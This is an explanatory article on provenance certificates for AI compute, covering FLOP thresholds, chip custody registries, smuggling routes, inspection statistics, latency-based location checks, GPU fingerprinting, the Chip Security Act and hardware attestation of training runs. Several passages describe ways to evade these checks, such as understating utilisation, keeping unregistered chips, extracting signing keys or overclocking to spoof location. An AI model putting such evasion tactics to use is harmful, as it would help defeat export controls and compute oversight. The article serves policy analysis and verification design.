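# Provenance certificates for AI chips and training runs, including runs begun before a rule

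## What is a provenance certificate for AI compute?

A provenance certificate for AI compute is a signed statement about the origin and history of an AI chip or an AI model, with evidence that someone other than the signer can check. The history covers who has held a chip, where and when, or how a developer trained a model, on what data and with how much computation. Governments have a reason to want such certificates because the European Union's AI Act imposes duties that depend on the amount of computation used to train a model, several proposed international agreements would do the same, and nobody outside the company concerned can reliably check that amount. No general certificate regime exists today, national or international, but there are proposals, a few working prototypes, export rules for chips, and duties on developers to notify authorities about large models.

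### Chips, training runs and thresholds

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100. Others, such as Google's TPUs, are built only for machine learning. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early and detailed design for checking rules on AI training. It distinguishes these data-centre chips from the graphics cards in gaming computers by their faster connections to other chips, which let thousands of them work on one model at once.

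The model is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. A training run is the computation that sets or changes those weights. The chips process a batch of data, calculate how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors, adjust all the weights slightly, and go on to the next batch. A large run takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies of the weights during it, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure does not force the run to start over. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a single copy of them takes up about 810 gigabytes.

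"Compute" can mean either the hardware or the amount of work the hardware does. The work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with total FLOP because the names are so similar. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

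A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or a ban applies. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise, and the provider must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Legislators like compute thresholds because more computation has tended to produce more capable models, and because a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. But compute is a crude proxy for capability. Pistillo and colleagues warn that better algorithms can reduce the computation a given capability requires, and they recommend treating a threshold as a filter that triggers closer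 scrutiny.

### Counting the computation

The usual estimate is a product of four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP per second is the manufacturer's rated maximum for one chip. Utilisation is the fraction of that maximum the chips achieve on average, and it stays well below one because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

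Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example, now a historical one, because Meta published the ingredients. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes training on up to 16,384 H100 chips at a utilisation of 38 to 43%. An H100 has a peak of about 990 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation the whole cluster therefore performs

16,384 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

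Dividing Meta's total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the run by the rate gives about 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days. The cluster would pass the European threshold on the eighteenth day. The 68-day figure is idealised because Meta used only 8,192 chips for part of the run. When the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission's method is to apply the formula to each period separately and add the results.

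The total can also be estimated from the model instead of the hardware. For large models of the most common design, the number of FLOP is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, which are the word fragments in the training data. With 405 billion weights, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. The hardware and model estimates should be similar, and a large gap would call for an explanation.

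Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs to verify. The peak speed is on the data sheet, and the number of chips and the time are facts about physical objects, which inspectors can in principle check. If a developer ran 16,384 H100s for 68 days and reported a utilisation of 10%, the calculated total would be 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the European threshold, although the true figure would be nearly four times that. An outsider can test whether a claimed utilisation is plausible, but a plausible figure may still be false. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool for machine-learning systems, calculates 39.1% for the Llama cluster, which is within Meta's range, but it does this by multiplying a predicted scaling efficiency of 93% by an assumed efficiency factor of 0.42.

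An upper bound on a run's compute can also be calculated without a utilisation figure, because chips cannot run faster than their peak. In 68 days, 16,384 H100s could have done at most 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the old American threshold of 10^26. A trustworthy record of chips and time would therefore be enough to show that the run was below the threshold, provided the peak figure fits the number format the run used and no other chips contributed. The second condition is called completeness, meaning that nothing relevant is missing from what the developer declared, and it is much harder to establish than anything in the formula.

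A certificate's total also depends on which computation is counted. The Commission includes computation used to generate non-public synthetic training data, even data the developer later discarded, but excludes failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count the parent model too. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, excluding the cost of R1, the more powerful model that had helped train it. Two accurate certificates could give very different totals for the same model, so each needs to state its counting rule.

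### The parts of a certificate

A provenance certificate has an issuer who signs it, a subject, a claim about that subject, evidence for the claim, a date, and a verifier who checks it. The prover is the party making the claim about its chips or runs, and may also be the issuer. Shavit assumes that the prover may well want to break the rule, but only if it can still appear compliant. That is a reasonable default for a company under commercial pressure or a government under military pressure.

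| Part | Chip: custody record | Model: training history |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The manufacturer, then each holder in turn | The developer, or the hardware that did the work |
| Subject | One chip, known by a serial number or a built-in key | One set of weights, known by its hash |
| Claim | Who held the chip, where, from when to when | Data, code, settings, chips and total FLOP |
| Evidence | Shipping papers, location checks, inspections | Logs, checkpoints, records signed during the run |
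| Date | The time of each handover | Start and end of the run, and times of publication |
| Verifier | An export authority or inspector | A regulator, or another country's inspectors |

A chip is in one place at a time, so its custody record can be continuous, and a missing month is visible as a gap. A model is data, so anyone who holds the weights can copy them perfectly, and further training that isn't recorded leaves no visible gap in the model's history. But even a flawless custody record doesn't show what the chip computed. The FLOP formula therefore draws on both histories. Custody records can support the number of chips and the seconds, and the training history has to supply the rest.

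*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) shows how detailed the claim about a model can be. Its scheme records the versions of the datasets, the training code, the software environment, settings such as the learning rate and the random seeds, the type of chip, and the start and end times. A signature ties this list to the exact bytes of the finished model, so that nobody can attach the list to a different file. A threshold rule would also need at least the number of chips and their utilisation, which the list omits.

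### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Most designs rely on a few cryptographic tools for their evidence. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone with the file can compute its hash, changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically infeasible. A commitment is a published hash that ties the prover to specific data at a given time without revealing the data. If the data are easy to guess, the prover adds a secret random number before hashing, because otherwise an outsider could hash guesses until one matched.

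A Merkle tree extends this to many files. Suppose a developer has four checkpoints, A, B, C and D. It hashes each one, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and hashes those two results to get the Merkle root. On 1 March it publishes the root and keeps everything else private. In September an inspector asks to see B. The developer hands over B, the hash of A, and the combined hash of C and D, and the inspector uses them to recompute the root. If it matches the published one, B has not changed since March, and the inspector has learned nothing about the contents of the other three. With a million files, the inspector would need only about 20 extra hashes.

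What the match leaves open is how B came about. The developer could have filled it with random numbers in February.

A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed that exact text. In attestation, the signer is a device using its own key, and the statement is usually about the device's identity or the software it is running. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that this environment can attest to its starting state and to the code inside it. The paper also distinguishes monitoring, which gives a regulator an account of what happened, from verification, which gives the regulator reason to believe that account.

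*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies such a certificate for a finished model's answers, and an auditor would check a training record in much the same way. The auditor traces the key of the device's security chip back to the manufacturer's published certificate, checks the signature, and compares the recorded software state with an approved list. Then the auditor compares the hash of the weights with the one the model's vendor published, and the hash of the answer with the one in the certificate. The paper criticizes ordinary server logs as self-certifying, because the company that writes the log also controls the system that could alter it. With attestation, the auditor has to trust the maker of the security chip instead, which is often an improvement but may not be between rival countries.

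### Why anyone wants certificates

Compute thresholds currently depend on developers' own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that none had an independent technical means of checking whether a reported figure was accurate or whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run. The European Commission's guidelines let providers choose how to estimate compute, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30% in their best judgement. A provider could therefore honestly report 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that took nearly 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold.

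The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can demand documents and impose fines. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. They covered safety, security, copyright and summaries of training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The power to demand documents helps, but the office still relies on developers to supply them.

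Outsiders have to trust the compute figures that companies volunteer. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. There is no particular reason to doubt the figure, but a competitor, or a foreign government deciding whether to hold back its own laboratories, has only Anthropic's word for it.

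That last situation has become less hypothetical. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to control the pace of automated AI development across the industry. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies welcomed the idea in comments to CNN, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The signatories argue that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. If so, each will want to see that the others have slowed down too. The statement does not mention certificates, chips or thresholds, so it is a sign of demand for something of this sort but does not endorse a particular design.

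More designs exist for chips than for runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and four include cryptographic proof of training. The technology also varies in readiness. Ansari rates cloud providers' billing and usage records as usable now, while on-chip meters that count FLOP still need research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware mechanisms of this type would take 18 months to four years to build and another four years to spread widely enough.

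### Evidence made during a run and evidence assembled afterwards

The arithmetic in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is consistent, and outsiders can test whether its figures are plausible, but Meta wrote the report after the work was done and chose what to include. A company also chooses what to include when it gathers old logs, invoices, electricity bills and checkpoints at an inspector's request. A developer can hash and sign all of these records today, and the signature will prove that the files exist today. If the developer has kept enough material, re-running parts of the training can test whether stored checkpoints fit the claimed code and data, but it cannot show that the developer handed over every run.

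Evidence made during a run tends to be stronger than evidence made afterward. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype in which the training platform hashes and signs the record of the run, so the engineer who submitted the job does not write that record later. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer publish commitments to the model's design, data and initial weights before the first step, and further commitments as training proceeds. The developer would thus commit to an account of the run before learning which steps an auditor will pick. By the researchers' own analysis, this is not enough, because a developer working alone could produce a consistent set of commitments for a computation that never took place. They therefore add an outside device that records the traffic between the machines during the run.

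Nobody can add such a witness after the training has happened. For a run that ended before a rule's cut-off date (the date from which the rule applies), a verifier will usually have only the records the developer happened to keep. If a run is still in progress on that date, its developer can commit to the current checkpoint and let outsiders observe the rest of the run, but the weeks or months of training that produced that checkpoint will have no witness.

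## How can a chip be followed from factory to data centre?

A chip should be easier to trace than a training run, because someone has to make, sell, ship and install it. Yet *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, observed that export officials have no reliable way to learn where an AI chip is running after its sale. A custody record would close that gap with a chain of signed handovers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes one as part of a system for halting very large training runs. Shavit's scheme also needs one, because an inspector who wants to check a random sample of a company's chips must first know which chips the company owns.

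### From the wafer to the rack

A chip factory prints many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Other plants then cut up the wafer and package the pieces. Shavit puts the number of factories that could print efficient AI chips in 2023 at fewer than two dozen worldwide, and suggests that inspectors could watch the key machines by video. Packaging is less concentrated, so Shavit would start the record with the wafers and make the most recent holder responsible for any that go missing. This would give a plant good reason to count a delivery before signing for it.

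Each finished chip needs an identity. A serial number burned into the chip is enough for a simple comparison, but it is easy to copy. Al Ramiah and colleagues would give every chip a cryptographic identifier, either built into the hardware or tied to its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the device. A chip with its own private key can attest to its identity, which a serial number cannot do. The manufacturer makes the first entry in a central registry, which then records the chip's owners, location, declared purpose and every transfer between organisations or across borders.

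The accuracy of that first entry depends on the factory's honesty. A factory could make an extra batch and leave it out of the registry, or give two chips the same number. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* reviews existing defences against attacks on chip production and concludes that no single technique is sufficient. It recommends combining several, applying the strictest checks to the most critical chips, and having neutral third parties do the verification.

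The table follows a single chip through its life. The main steps come from the two designs, and the entries for repair and destruction are extrapolated from them.

| Step | Who signs | What an inspector compares |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The chip factory | Identities issued, against wafer and output logs |
| Packaging and testing | Each plant, on receipt and on dispatch | Pieces in, against pieces out and rejects |
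| Registration | The manufacturer | The registry entry, against the chip's number and key |
| Sale | Seller and buyer | The invoice and the buyer's identity, against the new owner in the registry |
| Shipment | Carrier and customs office | Numbers in the crate, against the registry and the shipping papers |
| Installation | The data-centre operator | The chip in the rack, against the declared site |
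| Resale | Old owner and new owner | The chip at its new site, against both signatures |
| Repair | Owner and workshop | The faulty chip's number, the replacement's number and the return date |
| Destruction | Owner and an outside witness | The chip's number before shredding, against the entry that retires it |

Resale needs two signatures because a seller who signs alone can invent a buyer. Repairs probably cause more day-to-day trouble than resales. When an owner returns a failed chip and installs a replacement with a different number, two records have to change. If the registry lets a chip stay "in repair" indefinitely, the owner can use that status to hide it. An owner can also hide chips by reporting them destroyed, for example by blaming a warehouse fire for a thousand missing chips. Shavit would have the verifier investigate whenever one owner reports a large number of chips lost or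 damaged beyond recognition.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want customs officers to compare shipments with the registry and seize undeclared hardware. At the data centre, certified auditors would examine usage logs, access records and the chips' physical security. Software could also flag a chip that belongs to a laboratory in one region but reports activity from another. Much of this would have to be automatic because millions of chips are produced each year.

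### How chips go missing

Any such record is weakest at the link between an entry and the physical object. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS says smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor that imports chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Until the relabelling, every signature in the chain could be genuine. On 1 October 2026 the United States arrested a man accused of sending servers with more than $300 million of GPUs to China under papers for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported a March case in which prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to forward $2.5 billion of AI chips to China.

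Chip smuggling can look like legitimate shipping. TSMC makes and packages most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a chip may travel for several rounds of testing before it reaches a customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit organisation, traced three smuggling routes: purchases by Chinese universities, transshipment through Southeast Asia, and layers of corporate ownership. Some of the chips it followed went from Taiwan to Vietnam, where testing plants gave the trip a plausible purpose, and some of these then went on to Hong Kong. A customs officer who saw only one leg might find nothing wrong.

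It is uncertain how many chips are smuggled. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. *Chip Smuggling* (A Plebe's Site, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI puts the total by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100 equivalents", a unit that counts a chip faster than an H100 as more than one.

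Documented cases add up to much less than 450,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's figures from the C4ADS report put the university route at 56 chips worth $1.7 million over about half a year, and the Southeast Asian route at $13.4 million between 2022 and 2025. At the roughly $30,000 a chip implied by the university purchases, 450,000 chips would cost nearly $14 billion. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the authorities and the media had found only "insignificant" diversion, tiny compared with the capacity China already has. But the $2.5 billion prosecution is hard to call insignificant, and with no registry to compare against, a low count of discovered cases is weak evidence of a low total.

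A model's weights can also hold evidence of the type of GPU used to train it. Before training, software fills the weights with pseudorandom numbers in a pattern that depends on the GPU type. Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reported in November 2026 that the researcher Will Depue had found that traces of this pattern can survive the whole training run. On an Nvidia B300, a Blackwell-generation chip that the US does not allow to be sold to China, Depue reproduced 445 complete rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's initial weights, bit for bit. An H100 did not give the same result. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it found Blackwell traces in six models from four Chinese companies.

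This is good evidence of a chip's type but weak evidence of its location. A Chinese company can rent Blackwells in another country, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that such rentals supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. A rented chip can have a perfect custody record, so IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of the computation as separate things to verify.

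### Random inspection

The direct way to test a registry entry is to inspect the chip. Under Shavit's scheme, an inspector picks a serial number at random and asks the owner to produce that chip. If the number burned into the chip matches, the owner has not secretly resold it. The inspector also looks for signs of tampering. An owner who does not want foreign inspectors in the building can remove the server's storage drives and send it to a neutral site.

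Suppose a share f of the registered chips is missing. A single random check then finds the chip in its place with probability 1 − f, and n checks all find their chips in place with probability (1 − f)^n. So

probability of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing chip. Reaching the same chance takes 59 checks if 5% are missing and nearly 3,000 if 0.1% are missing.

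The formula does not include the size of the registry. This is convenient for inspectors but can be somewhat misleading, because a fixed percentage allows more missing chips as the registry grows. A missing 1% is 100 chips in a registry of 10,000, but 10,000 chips in a registry of a million, and 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. The verifier should therefore decide how many missing chips would matter and calculate f from that number.

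The owner must also commit to the list before the inspector draws the sample. The inspector must then check the sampled chips at short notice, because with two weeks' warning a company could fly a chip back from Shenzhen.

Shavit uses the same reasoning for the harder task of catching at least one chip that took part in a forbidden training run. Here f becomes the share of chips in the run multiplied by the chance that a participating chip has saved a trace of it. If an owner of 100,000 H100s spreads a run of about 10^25 FLOP over a year, the run needs only 314 chips at full speed, and 771 inspections a year would catch one of them with 90% probability. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculates about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 that the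 International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The task therefore looks manageable, provided that the chips have firmware that saves the traces.

These numbers apply only to chips in the registry. Inspectors pick chips from that list, so they will never pick an unlisted one. If a company registers 100,000 chips and keeps another 20,000 in an undeclared building, inspectors could check all 100,000 and find no problems.

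Inspectors can detect unlisted chips by comparing factory output with the registry. Suppose the factories' records show a million chips made, while the registry has 950,000 in service, 20,000 in transit or repair and 10,000 destroyed. Then 20,000 are unaccounted for, and nobody has to open a server to find this out. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that manufacturers report production and sales to a global registry, and that inspectors compare those reports with factory logs, customs papers and buyers' records. The method covers only chips made after the counting began, so it misses those sold before a registry existed. Shavit proposes searching for undeclared data centres as a backup, since large clusters need a lot of power and cooling.

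### Timing a signal

Inspectors are expensive, and a chip can be in another country a day after they leave. A remote location check can run every hour. GPS is a poor choice for this, because its signals are too weak to penetrate a data centre and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures delay. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so

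distance to the chip ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in a data centre across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. The chip's answer arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sends its request. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the signal travelled at most 1,200 km on the round trip, and the chip is at most 600 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Light moves at about two-thirds of its full speed in optical fibre, which raises the realistic minimum to 26 milliseconds. A cautious verifier will still calculate with the full speed, because a determined cheat might use a faster radio link.

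If the answer takes 30 milliseconds instead, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 km. It could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a day when the network is congested. Owners and networks can add delay but cannot remove it, so only a fast answer proves that the chip is near. Using several landmark servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. The result is still a region, much less precise than the position a phone reports. El Español, drawing on an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, compares the idea to Apple's Find My service, which slightly overstates its precision.

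The method is cheap. IAPS estimates that it would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers, each costing about $25,000 a year, according to Transformer. At most, that is $12.5 million a year, the price of roughly 400 smuggled chips. A demonstration with H100s used Google's existing cloud servers as landmarks. Google also tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, two people familiar with its operations told Reuters.

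### Telling one chip from another

The timing shows only where the signing key is. If the owner can extract the key from the chip in Johor and put it in a small computer in the same building, that computer will answer on time wherever the chip goes. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its security features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Laboratory equipment such as focused ion beams could recover the keys.

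One proposal is to identify each chip by its physical quirks, since no two chips come out of the factory exactly alike. A GPU contains many small processors, and the test makes them race to read and increase a shared counter. Tiny hardware differences affect which processor gets there first, and the order of arrival over many rounds serves as the chip's fingerprint. The verifier sends a random number, called a seed, that changes which processors race and with what delays, so the owner cannot simply replay an old answer. The manufacturer would record each chip's responses to many seeds before selling it.

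Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200s, the model after the H100, with two seeds and ten runs for each seed. They used eight of every ten runs as the reference and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run and 100% of the time from the better match of two runs. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the second result was 98.5%.

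These results are encouraging, but they come from only 24 chips. Identifying one chip among 100,000 is much harder, and even if the single-run accuracy held, a 1.2% error rate would mean 1,200 misidentified chips in a fleet of that size. The researchers also say the fingerprints need testing after transport and restarts, at different temperatures and over a chip's working life.

Timing is also a problem, because each fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to compute and the verifier has to subtract that time before calculating a distance. An owner who speeds up the computation by 1%, perhaps by running the chip above its rated clock speed, gains 29 milliseconds. In that time a signal can travel 4,350 km and back, so the chip could be in Shenzhen while appearing to be in Johor. Tee and Happel recognise this kind of attack. Until someone shortens the test or makes its running time very predictable,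 a fingerprint looks more useful for confirming a chip's identity during an inspection than for locating it remotely.

A separate experiment supports the basic idea. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) measured how long each small processor in a GPU takes to reach the chip's shared memory cache. Two chips of the same model had almost identical averages, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the patterns across their processors differed enough for a classifier to tell the chips apart every time. Because the experiment compared only two chips, it shows that individual patterns exist but not how many chips they could distinguish.

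### When a chip does not answer

A chip cannot respond to a location check if it has no power, is in a crate or a workshop, or is on a network cut off from the internet. A smuggled chip may also not respond because its new owner has disconnected it, and the verifier cannot tell these cases apart. A rule that treats every missed check as a violation will penalise owners for ordinary maintenance, but one that ignores missed checks will let smugglers avoid detection by disconnecting their chips.

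Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied location checks as a way to enforce export controls. According to CSET's summary, timed signals and physical inspections are the two best methods, and signals are the more cost-effective. CSET concludes that the most effective system would probably rely on signals and add a small number of inspections.

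A made-up example shows why the combination works. Of 10,000 registered chips, smugglers have taken 100 and disconnected them. About 4% of the other 9,900 are off at any time for ordinary reasons, which adds 396 silent chips. One in five of the 496 silent chips is therefore missing. An inspector who draws only from the silent chips needs about 14 checks for a 95% chance of finding a missing one, against about 300 when drawing from the whole registry. Some checks should still go to chips that respond, because a smuggler who has extracted a missing chip's key could fake its responses and keep it off the silent list.

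### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring some of this by law. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, and the Senate later added it to its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

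The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Its effect will depend largely on which mechanisms the department accepts. An early draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed periodic on-site audits, timed signals through a landmark server, or periodic certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. A November account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists much the same options. Company certification is the weakest because it involves no independent check of the chip, so if most exporters choose it, the Act will improve paperwork but provide little verification.

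Industry objected first that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could of course do it. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The objection is hard to sustain, however, because Nvidia already has a tool for locating chips. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025, estimates where a chip is from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool and would check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip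 export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

Critics also disputed the original bill's 180-day deadline for companies, saying that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. According to Transformer, James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute answered that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. If he is right, the job needs new firmware but not a new chip. IAPS thought six months might be enough.

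Nvidia's more serious worry is that foreign customers will avoid chips they suspect of spying on them. Chinese regulators have asked whether location features could serve as back doors. Nvidia says that its chips contain no back doors and no "kill switches" that could disable them remotely. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that location software could not slow down a chip or reveal what it is computing. Supporters also argue that the United States could approve more exports if it could see where the chips went. John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor, said after the committee vote that the bill would protect American jobs and industry, in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

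The reply about kill switches is correct for this bill, which would locate chips and could not turn them off, but it may soon be out of date. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. That plan gives foreign buyers some reason to doubt today's assurances. A rival government would also object to Fleet Intelligence because Nvidia runs the timing servers and the audits are for the US Commerce Department. An agreement between countries would require landmark servers and firmware that both sides could inspect for themselves.

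## How can hardware certify what was computed on it?

An inspector who finds a registered chip in its declared rack still does not know whether it has been used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. A workload certificate would settle this. It is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the model, data and code used in a computation the hardware carried out. Its value depends on the software running on the chip, who controls the signing key, and whether the owner has handed over all the certificates.

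### Starting a chip with approved software

Secure boot controls which system software a chip can run. When the chip powers on, it runs a short program stored in read-only memory at the factory. This program checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and starts it only if the signature is valid. That firmware checks the next piece the same way, and so on up to the operating system. Whoever holds the key that signs firmware, normally the chip's designer, therefore decides what the chip will run.

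Many servers also have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that records what the server loads. Its registers accept new entries but software cannot overwrite them. For each component the server loads, the TPM computes

new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the component)

A malicious program can add an entry after it loads, but it cannot undo earlier entries. On request, the TPM signs the register values with its private key, and a verifier compares them with the values that approved software would produce. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes a similar process for its GPUs, in which a tool collects signed evidence from the GPU and compares it with Nvidia's published "golden" measurements of genuine firmware and drivers.

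If the values match, the chip is genuine and started properly, but the match doesn't show what job the chip ran next. In confidential computing, the hardware also signs the result of the job. Several parties first encrypt their data so that only one agreed program, on one identified piece of hardware, can read it. A developer can let a regulator test a model this way without handing over the weights, and the regulator can keep the test questions secret.

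Certifying a large training run requires hardware attestation to work across thousands of chips at once. Nvidia says confidential computing now covers a whole rack of its Vera Rubin system, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The 16,384 chips of Meta's Llama cluster would fill 228 such racks. A talk at CC Summit (2026) presented an Nvidia method for linking several machines and described the challenge of attesting dozens of devices as a single system.

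### From declaration to certificate

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) explains how secure boot could support workload certificates. The design requires secure boot to be at least tamper-evident, meaning that an owner cannot disable it without leaving traces. Confidential computing helps but is optional.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 8,000 H100s. When it loads the job, it declares that the job is training and lists the memory locations and data packets that will hold the weights and training data. It doesn't have to declare the code separately, because it must load the code anyway. The system software then checks the declaration against the code and the data moving through the cluster. For example, chips regularly pool their results during training in an operation called all-reduce. This operation involves the real weights, so something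 is wrong if the declared weights are never part of it.

The system software can run these checks itself and have the chips sign the result. The verifier can also run them through confidential computing, which keeps the tests secret and limits what the verifier learns to a few bits, such as pass or fail. Or the chips can sign a log of the data for the verifier to test later. Tests may improve while the log is stored, so a developer who could fool this year's checks may still be caught by those run three years from now.

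Certification is difficult mainly because developers can disguise what they compute. A developer could declare a routine job and hide the weights of a forbidden model in its harmless-looking output, so a verifier cannot assume that whatever goes into the cluster is training data and whatever comes out is the model. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that training code has the usual structure, in which one function measures the model's error, another calculates how to change the weights, and a third makes the change. A verifier could also repeat parts of the computation. But Baker and colleagues list reliably identifying deliberately obscured weights and data as an unsolved problem.

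A few chips in a cluster could also lack the approved software and pass instructions to the others without logging anything. To prevent this, each chip would request a certificate from its neighbours showing that they run the approved software, or the cluster's controlling processor would list every chip in the workload certificate.

### Certificates that never reach the verifier

A developer can hide a forbidden job without forging anything, by letting the chips sign an accurate certificate and then deleting it. The verifier then sees only genuine certificates for permitted work. This is the completeness problem again, and Baker and colleagues offer four remedies that a verifier could combine.

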